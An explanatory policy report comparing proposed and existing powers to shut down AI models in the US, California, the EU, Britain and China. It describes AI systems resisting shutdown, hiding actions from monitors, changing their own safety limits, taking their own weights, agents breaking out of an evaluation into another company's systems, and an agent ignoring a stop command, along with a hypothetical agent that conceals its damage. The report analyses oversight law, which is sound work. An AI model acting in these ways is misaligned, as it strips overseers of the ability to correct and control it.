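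Three rival plans appeared during the autumn. Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, that would require officials to persuade a federal judge before ordering a shutdown. An expert panel recommended a shutdown power for California, and three members of Congress outlined another federal shutdown power in the SAFE AI Act. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes the Sanders–Casar bill as a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would not be an emergency power.

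### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep a working means of switching off their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out each order itself, without giving officials their own switch.

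The bill covers companies that meet two financial tests. The AI system must have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to outsiders, through a hosted service or similar means, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial use. In practice, it would also leave out a mid-sized firm that adapts a developer's model for hacking work and runs it in rented space.

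The revenue test may miss the newest models. A model released this year earned nothing last year, so it would not meet the test if the department treated each model as a separate technology. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, had no revenue in 2025. But a court might well read "technology" to include a company's whole line of models. The bill also requires the Secretary to update the definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that, so the department could probably fix the problem without new legislation.

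#### The trigger

The Secretary may issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

1. The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. It does something its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
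4. It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

Only the second kind requires harm. Read literally, the third would let the Secretary act against a coding agent that hid one failed test from its monitoring software. The main restraint is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

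The trigger is narrow in that the incident must already have happened. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, praised it for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill mentions credible risk only when describing the technical measures that companies may have to prepare. If testers found that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, but nobody had yet used it that way, the Secretary would have no covered incident to cite.

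The bill also excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or other structured testing. This is sensible because testers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown, and a company that risked an emergency order each time would have a reason to test less. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July attack on Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI evaluation and involved a model the company had not released. The exclusion might therefore cover the incident that prompted the bill.

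Government lawyers could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken into another company's computers are no longer in one. It is also unclear whether the bill covers the June bypass. A model that a user has tricked into attacking a bank is arguably pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, but the known demonstration came from Amazon's researchers, and Anthropic could call that structured testing. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to both incidents. The bill would cover them more clearly if the sponsors added a sentence about tests that escape the controlled environment and another about misuse.

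#### What an order could require

An order could require a company to stop the model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. When the department writes its rules, it must also consider requiring companies to be able to take less drastic steps, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. For instance, if a model had started writing working attack code, the company might disable its programming tools but let hospitals keep using it to summarise records. None of the listed measures clearly applies to a training run.

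A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records of what the system did. It must also notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied, and the department then checks compliance by audit or inspection. Because the company cannot comply by deleting the weights, investigators can study the fault, and the company can restore the model if the order was a mistake. However, the weights of a dangerous model would still exist, and the bill sets no security standard for storing them.

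The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court, no expiry date for the order, and no condition for lifting it. A developer that repaired its model on the tenth day would have no formal way to ask the department to look again. The law on transporting hazardous materials is much better on this point, because its orders normally lapse if a requested review runs past its deadline.

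A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for breaking an emergency order and up to $2 million for other violations, in each case after notice and a hearing. A very successful company might earn $20 million a day from a frontier model, so the fine alone may not deter it. The department can also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company that defied a judge's injunction would be in contempt of court. Minor violations do not count if the company corrects them within 30 days.

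The reporting deadline is poorly suited to an emergency power. A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to tell the department, so the Secretary might not hear of a concealed attack until two weeks after the company did.

### Anthropic's draft

The draft AEGIS Act would let a federal judge suspend an AI model at the Commerce Department's request. Politico obtained the draft, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* summarises Politico's report. Independent evaluators registered with the department would examine each developer periodically. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department could then apply to the federal district court in Washington for a suspension, but could not suspend the model on its own authority. No other federal agency could halt a model's development, deployment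 or internal use.

The judge could act only against a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The draft requires only that the danger be imminent, not that anyone has already died, though headlines such as Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* may give the impression that 50 people have to die first. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the draft would let a judge stop the model that helps a novice make a pathogen, if Commerce could show that somebody was close to using the pathogen.

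The threshold is high but not unusual. California law defines catastrophic risk in almost the same terms, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found similar figures across the US bills it compared. Lieu and Moran are the exception, with a threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million.

The draft builds on a policy framework from June, in which Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The budget test would cover a rich laboratory that had not sold anything yet, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would not, however capable the laboratory's models were.

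#### Critics and defenders

Anthropic wrote the draft of this law and would be one of the companies subject to it. Truthout, a left-wing outlet, objects that developers could pay their own evaluators. The draft allows this only if the pay does not depend on the results, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of the testing organisation METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. California's panel suggests that state officials might assign the evaluators instead.

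Anthropic would also gain from the draft's ban on other routes, which would probably prevent a repeat of the June letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent without asking a judge. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* quotes Anthropic defending these as "sensible policies" that it has advocated openly since June.

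Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators from both parties, who have no stake in Anthropic, were also debating whether to give courts a role when the government wants to block a model's release. Requiring officials to show a judge their evidence would make it harder for them to punish a company over an unrelated quarrel, as many observers suspected they were doing in June.

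Requiring a court order delays a shutdown. A federal judge can issue a temporary order within hours, but government lawyers must first assemble evidence and explain it to the judge, who may know little about AI. Congress could reduce the delay by letting the Commerce Department suspend a model for three days while it goes to court. Anthropic's draft doesn't allow this, which seems to be its worst weakness in a fast-moving cyberattack.

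### California's report and the SAFE AI Act outline

California's panel would give the developer the first chance to act. Its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November with the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The panel's four members included Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI alignment and the design of legal systems.

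Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the state could order an immediate shutdown if a system posed an imminent danger and its developer could not or would not contain it. CalMatters describes a narrower power that applies when a company refuses to act. The difference matters if the company has lost control of its model, because the state would then have to send the order to someone else, such as the cloud company whose machines the model is using.

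Officials would also have to choose the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The AI Kill Switch Act lacks these limits or states them only loosely. The panel would also prepare for emergencies. Random Lengths News reports that companies would need verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models. They would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, instead of the 15 days now allowed under state law.

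Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, who led the 2024 survey of existing federal authorities over AI, praising the report's "detailed guidance on emergency shutdown authorities". Legislators would still have to decide what counts as catastrophic. If they reuse the state's current definition, which requires more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single event, California's trigger will be very similar to Anthropic's.

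Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released their outline of the SAFE AI Act a day later, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The act would require frontier developers to provide safety frameworks and incident reports. It would also create a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a risk-management blog. Bureau of AI objects that this phrase, like California's "emergency", requires a judgement without telling officials what evidence they need.

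The complaint is fair, although the proposal is only an outline and older safety laws use equally broad words. The sponsors could borrow the definition of an imminent hazard used in the 2016 ban on Samsung phones in aircraft, which depends on whether the harm could occur before an ordinary proceeding would end.

Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development or deployment after making a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", CFO Dive reports. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, it would not require an incident first. Requiring a written finding would also correct a fault of Lutnick's June letter, which gave no facts.

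### The four compared

The proposals differ most on the trigger and on who decides.

| Question | AI Kill Switch Act | AEGIS draft | California report | SAFE AI Act outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the trigger? | An incident has occurred, such as concealment, resistance to shutdown, or unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Imminent catastrophic danger, or a serious risk of losing human control, that the developer cannot or will not contain | Serious and immediate danger |
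| Who decides, and who can overrule them? | Secretary of Homeland Security; a federal appeals court | A federal judge, at Commerce's request; a higher court | State officials; the courts | The federal government; the courts |
| What may they order? | Anything from suspended accounts to full shutdown, with the weights preserved | Suspension of the model | The least restrictive measure that works, up to immediate shutdown | A halt to the dangerous model |
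| How long does it last? | No expiry date and no stated condition for release | For the judge to decide | Until the imminent danger has passed | For the bill's text to settle |
| Who bears the cost? | The developer, even if the order was a mistake | The developer, which may also pay the evaluators | The developer, under ordinary takings law | The developer, unless the bill provides otherwise |

A hypothetical case shows how much the triggers matter. A developer sells an agent that handles purchasing for manufacturers. The underlying model cost $300 million in computing to train and earned $2 billion last year. Over ten days, the agent places thousands of useless orders, hides them from the developer's monitoring software and costs customers $200 million. Nobody is hurt, and the agent is still running when the developer finds out.

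Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could order a shutdown the same day. The concealment alone is enough to allow the order, and the damage is twice the $100 million threshold. If the developer waited until the deadline to request reconsideration, it would have a decision by the seventh day, since no reply by then would count as a refusal.

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would probably lose. The agent has evaded its developer's control, which is one of the listed sources of danger, but the damage so far is only a fifth of the $1 billion threshold. At $20 million a day, reaching the threshold would take another 40 days, even if the judge counted the losses so far. Commerce would need evidence that much greater harm was about to happen, such as hidden instructions to empty every customer's account on Friday.

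California would have no reason to act if the developer withdrew the agent promptly. If the developer refused, officials would have to argue that an agent hiding its actions creates a serious risk of losing human control, because $200 million in losses falls well short of the state's current definition of a catastrophe. The situation would probably qualify as a "serious and immediate danger" under the SAFE AI Act while the losses continue, though a court could reasonably find that a purely financial danger does not.

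If the developer switches the agent off before any official calls, the danger is no longer imminent, so three of the four powers no longer apply. The Secretary of Homeland Security could still issue an order because a covered incident has occurred, but the order would have to be mild to be proportionate. It might only require the developer to keep the weights and records for investigators.

### Objections and replies

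Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave three reasons for opposing the AI Kill Switch Act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He expects officials to misuse the power or cause unforeseen problems. He also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to be safer.

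Thierer's first objection is largely right about the emergency order, given the 15-day reporting period. It is weaker against the other half of the bill, since a company with a tested way of stopping its model can act without waiting for the federal government. Developers do not always have such a method. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent did not respond to a stop command and bypassed several safeguards before staff intervened manually.

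The sponsors answer the second objection by saying that the government has already shown it will act without a suitable law. Lieu wants it to have "clear authority and process" instead. LawAI, the research institute where Bullock works, argues similarly that, whether or not the danger was real, the June order relied on legally questionable powers and gave the company no due process. But the AI Kill Switch Act would leave the existing powers in place, which weakens this reply. A Commerce Secretary who disliked the Act's procedures could still send an export-control letter. Anthropic's draft does try to prevent the government from using other powers, which is its main advantage over the House bill.

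The false baseline is a better argument against detailed safety standards than against this bill, which requires little beyond the ability to stop. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, answers critics who fear for innovation that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects customers to trust developers who can shut down their agents. He may be right, but then developers would have a commercial reason to build that capability without the bill, and his argument has little bearing on whether an official should be able to order its use. Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters favoured requiring a shutdown capability. As the office describes it, the question concerned companies' ability to stop a model, not the government's power to order a shutdown.

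In October, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) objected that lawmakers had left dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when it would be justified. The two plans published in November did not settle these questions.

If more than one proposal passes, it will be less clear who decides. Homeland Security might decide that slowing the purchasing agent was enough while California ordered it offline. Anthropic's draft would prevent such a conflict between federal agencies, but it is unclear whether it would stop a state from issuing its own order.

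An order's reach is also uncertain when several companies serve the same model. The AI Kill Switch Act covers a company that operates a system incorporating someone else's model, if the company earns enough from it. A large cloud provider that resells the model might therefore need its own order. The bill does not specify whether an order to the developer would bind the provider.

The House bill and the AEGIS draft make opposite mistakes about when the government could act. The House bill would let Homeland Security act over a trivial concealment but not over a well-founded forecast of mass death. The AEGIS draft would let Commerce act on such a forecast but not over $200 million in actual damage. A better rule would allow brief, mild orders after a serious warning sign, such as concealment, and require evidence of imminent catastrophe for anything longer. The AI Kill Switch Act's graduated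 measures would suit the brief orders, and the judge in Anthropic's proposal would suit the longer ones.

### Where the proposals stand

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) has been with the House Homeland Security Committee since July. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If that fails, the bill lapses and he will have to reintroduce it, though from a stronger position. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus in November, and the midterm elections gave the party at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which is more than the party holds. President Trump said in September that existing law was adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new rules for AI.

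In November, Baker Botts described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. The SAFE AI Act is still an outline. Trahan has published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would keep more protective state laws, but the new text had not appeared by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. The revision could matter to California, because the version introduced in July would have barred states from adding obligations on audits and incident reporting.

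California may well be the first to enact shutdown authority. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation, and he asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. They return to Sacramento on 7 December. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law" if lawmakers have not done so by January.

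## Powers to withdraw a model in the European Union, Britain and China

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the European Union's executive, has been able to demand that a developer restrict an AI model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Congress and California are still debating similar powers. Britain has a broad emergency statute that was not written with AI in mind, and its government rejected a shutdown power in September. China also relies mainly on general laws, but its officials have used such laws against technology companies.

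### The European Union

The EU's power comes from the AI Act of 2024, which applies to general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most capable models have extra safety duties because these models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, so a developer answers to one authority instead of 27 national ones.

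A case would normally go through four steps:

1. **Alert.** A scientific panel of independent experts can warn the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission doesn't have to wait for an alert.
2. **Information.** The Commission can demand the developer's technical documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, each request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
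3. **Evaluation.** The AI Office can test the model if the documents are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.
4. **Measures.** The Commission can then "request" changes to the model, or its restriction, withdrawal or recall, under the European Commission's *Article 93*.

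If a developer ignores such a "request", the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. But the Commission must hear the developer before imposing a fine, and a fine does not itself take the model out of use.

#### What the Commission must show

Under Article 93, the Commission can demand compliance with the duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation wherever this is "necessary and appropriate". It can make a developer reduce a danger only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The article sets no condition beyond "necessary and appropriate" for the harshest measures, which are restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model.

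The Commission could therefore argue that it may withdraw a model before finishing an evaluation. A developer would reply that EU law requires every measure to be proportionate, so the harshest measures can't require less evidence than milder ones. The developer's argument is probably stronger in ordinary cases, but a court might well accept the Commission's in a real emergency.

A model need not have harmed anyone to be withdrawn, because the EU's definition of systemic risk, which Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces, includes "reasonably foreseeable" damage to public health, safety or security. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen might therefore qualify before anyone had tried to make one, which it could not under the AI Kill Switch Act.

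#### How fast it could act

The AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission to act. Its procedural rights come from an older EU regulation on product safety checks, which gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. In theory, the Commission could therefore order a withdrawal within a day.

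In practice, gathering the evidence would probably take much longer. Testers need access to the model and time to examine it, and the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If a developer whose model poses a systemic risk offers to fix the problem during these talks, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the case. Such a settlement would be more orderly than Anthropic's with the US Commerce Department in June, because a formal decision would set out the developer's obligations.

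The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 in its first four months. It could be holding unannounced talks, since the Act protects companies' confidential information. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties under the Act, so a demand based on a breach of those duties would work mainly against newer models.

European regulators have acted faster under other laws. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing privacy breaches and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after making changes. A European authority can therefore get a foreign chatbot withdrawn almost at once. But the Italian authority could act only on data protection grounds, and there may be no such grounds for withdrawing a model that writes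 excellent attack code.

#### Training and internal use

Withdrawing a model from the market would not stop its developer from training a successor or using the model internally. The EU AI Act defines "making available on the market" as supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, and training a model does not supply it to anyone. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its preamble suggests that the Act does not cover most purely internal use.

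The exemption is partial. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, which can happen before training ends. Once a model with systemic risk is on the market, the developer must also protect it against theft, so the Commission could demand better security for weights on the developer's own servers. Even if the Commission's powers had already begun in July, it could have done little about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face from an internal test that month.

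### Britain's emergency statute

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the British government make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, with almost the same force as an Act of Parliament. Three conditions apply:

1. An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
2. The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it.
3. The need is urgent.

An emergency means an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. Threats to human welfare include loss of life, damage to property, and disruption of energy supplies, communications or health services. An AI agent shutting down hospitals would clearly meet this definition.

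The King normally makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay. The regulations can allow property to be confiscated or destroyed, with or without compensation, and can ban specified activities. Ministers could use them to close a data centre, seal a model's weights or halt a training run in Britain. The regulations must be proportionate and compatible with human rights law, and courts can strike them down. The maximum prison sentence for breaking them is three months, which might not deter a determined company.

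Ministers must present the regulations to Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even approved regulations expire 30 days after ministers make them, though ministers can make new ones.

It is less clear whether ministers could act before an attack begins. If testers discovered that a public model could disable the power grid, government lawyers could argue that the model's availability was already a situation threatening serious damage. A judge might accept this argument if the ability was real and the safeguards had failed. The argument would be much weaker for a training run that might produce such a model next year, because the danger would hardly be urgent.

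Ministers have also been reluctant to use Part 2. They did not invoke it even during the Covid-19 pandemic, relying instead on public health law and a new Act that Parliament passed in a few days. Officials would be using the power for the first time, probably without having told any data centre what to expect.

### The "last-resort" amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a power specifically for AI in 2026, with support from the campaign group ControlAI, as Computer Weekly reported. He told MPs on 2 June that Britain had "no big red button to shut down a data centre" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). His statement overlooks the Civil Contingencies Act, but he was right that no law required data centres to prepare for a shutdown order.

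Sobel wanted to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's rules for protecting essential computer systems. Eleven MPs sponsored his clause with him, including Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru members. The text, in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have allowed regulations empowering a minister to shut down data centres, or AI systems that they run. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

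- there is a security or operational compromise of a relevant computer network;
- an AI system caused it or contributed to it;
- it carries a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The regulations would also have required data centres to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, a data centre would have had to report on the incident and fix the cause before restarting. The minister would have had to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. The equipment, secure line and drills are probably the most useful part of the clause, because the government could not put them in place through emergency regulations made on the day of an attack.

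The clause was narrower than Sobel suggested. He told MPs that it would cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, and that the government could act on sufficient evidence that things would go wrong. But under the text, the government could act only once a compromise existed, and only if it was caused by a system already available to many people in Britain or to essential services. The clause would not cover a model still in training, however dangerous the model looked.

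The clause made it an offence to neglect the preparations but not to disobey the shutdown order, so the later regulations would have had to deal with disobedience. If officials closed a site themselves, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or order compensation.

MPs never voted on Sobel's clause. They debated the Bill on 16 June and voted on three other amendments, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, then tabled a revised version in the House of Lords. According to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), his version would cover widely used AI systems whether or not a data centre deploys them. It would also put duties on the systems' providers and set a maximum sentence of two years for neglecting the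 preparations.

#### The government's answer

The British government rejected the idea of a kill switch in September. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, the government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same model was available or under development elsewhere. That argument is reasonable for a model that helps people design weapons, but weak for an agent that is attacking hospitals from a data centre near London, since switching off the data centre would at least interrupt the attack.

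A better reason for caution is that closing an Amazon or Microsoft data centre could cut off public services unrelated to the dangerous model. In the June debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited an official estimate that the two companies together hold 70% to 80% of Britain's public cloud market (Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)). An order against a single AI system would avoid most of the collateral damage, and both versions of the clause allowed such an order.

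On 12 October the British government said it would explore strengthening the Bill against AI risks, including through better reporting of near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that a week later the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats.

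The Lords added a clause on AI agents to the Bill, but it does not cover shutdowns. Miller explains in *Cyber security* that it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When the Bill returned to the Commons, Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, and the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller, whose own company monitors its AI agents, complains that near misses would be reported voluntarily, if at all.

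Part 4 of the Bill may be more useful in an emergency. It would let a minister issue directions for national security, as a minister told the Commons committee in February (Parallel Parliament (2026)). The Bill regulates data centres, so a minister might be able to direct one to disconnect a customer. It is unclear whether the Bill covers a chatbot's developer, so a peer, Baroness Kidron, tabled an amendment to find out. The government would show its directions to Parliament by default, but it reserves the right not to where national security prevents this, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

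Around the start of December the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency next year. Seeking an agreement fits the government's September argument that British action alone would not be enough.

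### China

Chinese officials could restrict a model under several binding laws, though none was written for an AI catastrophe. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, by Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), reviews these laws and a growing body of official guidance. The guidance covers AI emergencies in much more detail than the laws do, but companies have no legal duty to follow it.

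| Instrument | Binding on companies? | Use in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law | Yes | Officials can close premises, restrict equipment, stop hazardous production and requisition property |
| Cybersecurity Law, amended in 2025 | Yes | Officials can order fixes, suspend services and, with the State Council's approval, restrict networks in an area |
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Yes | Regulators can suspend a public AI service and have a foreign one blocked |
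| National Emergency Response Plan, 2025 | No; it directs officials | Puts AI security on a list of risks to monitor, beside earthquakes and epidemics |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, updated 2025 | No | Identifies loss of control and weapons misuse as risks |
| Emergency guidelines for generative AI, 2025 | No | Sets four levels of severity and suggests how companies should respond |

China's Emergency Response Law covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to social order. An AI agent that shut down a power station could count as an accident or a threat to social order, so officials could probably use the law even though it doesn't mention AI. The law requires the government to return requisitioned property after use and compensate the owner for any loss.

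The Interim Measures are China's closest equivalent to the EU's withdrawal power. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must register it and pass a security assessment before launch. If the provider later breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the breach is serious, regulators can suspend the service. As in the EU, the rules do not cover a model that the developer does not offer to the public. To restrict a training run or internal test, officials would have to use the broader emergency or cybersecurity laws.

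Chinese regulators can act quickly, as they did against the ride-hailing company Didi. On 2 July 2021, two days after Didi's shares began trading in New York, the internet regulator opened a security review. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, citing illegal collection of personal data. People who already had the app could keep using it, but it did not return to app stores until January 2023.

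Zhang and colleagues write that China's AI rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes is still underdeveloped. They recommend requiring frontier developers to test for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safeguards for each level of danger. This would give officials earlier warning, but they already have ample power to stop a company. A voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI contains the clearest Chinese provision for halting development. It sets "red lines" that, if crossed, can lead to restrictions on further development or release.

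### How the three compare

| | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Ten working days' notice unless urgent, plus time for any evaluation | Possibly hours, once ministers have a draft | Days or less |
| Legal certainty | The law names the power, but its conditions are untested | A broad power that may not cover early warnings | Wide authority for officials, little predictability for companies |
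| Independent review | EU courts | Courts, and a vote in Parliament | Weak |
| Training and internal use | Mostly outside the Act | Within reach in Britain during an emergency | Within reach in China under general law |

The EU offers the best combination of clear authority and independent review. A developer can challenge a withdrawal in the EU's General Court, which can suspend the measure while it considers the case. Anthropic had much narrower grounds for challenging the June order in an American court. In Britain, the parliamentary vote adds a political check that the EU and China lack, although a government with a large majority would probably win the vote. A Chinese company can also sue, but the courts answer to the Communist Party, and Didi publicly accepted a fine of about $1.2 billion.

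The EU is slow to act, but the Commission could reduce the delay by arranging access to frontier models before anything goes wrong, so that an evaluation takes days instead of weeks. Britain is poorly prepared. Its AI Security Institute already has testers, but they lost access to Anthropic's models when the June order took effect.

### Models hosted abroad

Most frontier models run in American data centres, which European and British inspectors cannot enter. The AI Act deals with this by covering any developer that supplies a model in the EU, wherever the computers are, and most foreign developers must appoint a representative there. If someone found another bypass like the one in Fable 5, the Commission could ask Anthropic to stop serving Europeans. Anthropic would have a strong reason to comply, because the fine depends on its worldwide revenue. Americans could still use the model, and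 so could Europeans who disguised their location.

Britain has less authority over a foreign developer. Sobel's clause depended on data centres and a network that had already been compromised, so a newly discovered bypass would not have triggered it. Ministers could use emergency regulations to make British internet providers block a service, if they could show that a serious emergency was near. The October amendment may eventually extend their powers. Smith (2026) describes it in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* as giving the government broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. But a foreign company could refuse to admit British inspectors, and the government would then need a way to penalise it in Britain.

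China can cut off a foreign model more easily than the European Union or Britain can, because it already filters internet traffic at its borders. Under the Interim Measures, the internet regulator must have foreign AI services blocked if they break Chinese rules. Blocking would have little effect on American models, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China.

None of these powers would stop an AI agent running in Virginia from attacking a hospital in Lyon, because the agent does not need European customers. French officials could block the addresses it was using, but it might switch to others. To shut it down, they would need the developer's cooperation or help from the US government, whose authority over a model running in the United States is still unclear.

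## How much proof is needed before acting

The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a danger once it has a "serious and substantiated concern", and British ministers can make emergency regulations when an emergency is about to occur. Neither rule specifies how likely the danger must be. American courts have not set a minimum probability either, but they have been deciding for more than a century when officials may act before holding a hearing.

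### Acting before the hearing

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking anyone's property without "due process of law", which normally means some kind of hearing beforehand. An important emergency exception comes from a dispute over 47 barrels of poultry. In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded the barrels from a cold-storage company in order to destroy them as rotten. The company insisted that the poultry was wholesome and refused, so the inspectors stopped its entire business.

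In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the city could destroy bad food without a prior hearing. The company had argued that the poultry would keep for three months in storage, leaving plenty of time for a hearing. The Court replied that someone would have to guard the barrels in the meantime and might fail, and that the legislature could decide whether to take that risk. But the inspectors' finding did not bind the owner, who could sue them afterwards. The inspectors would then have to convince a jury that the food had been unfit to eat.

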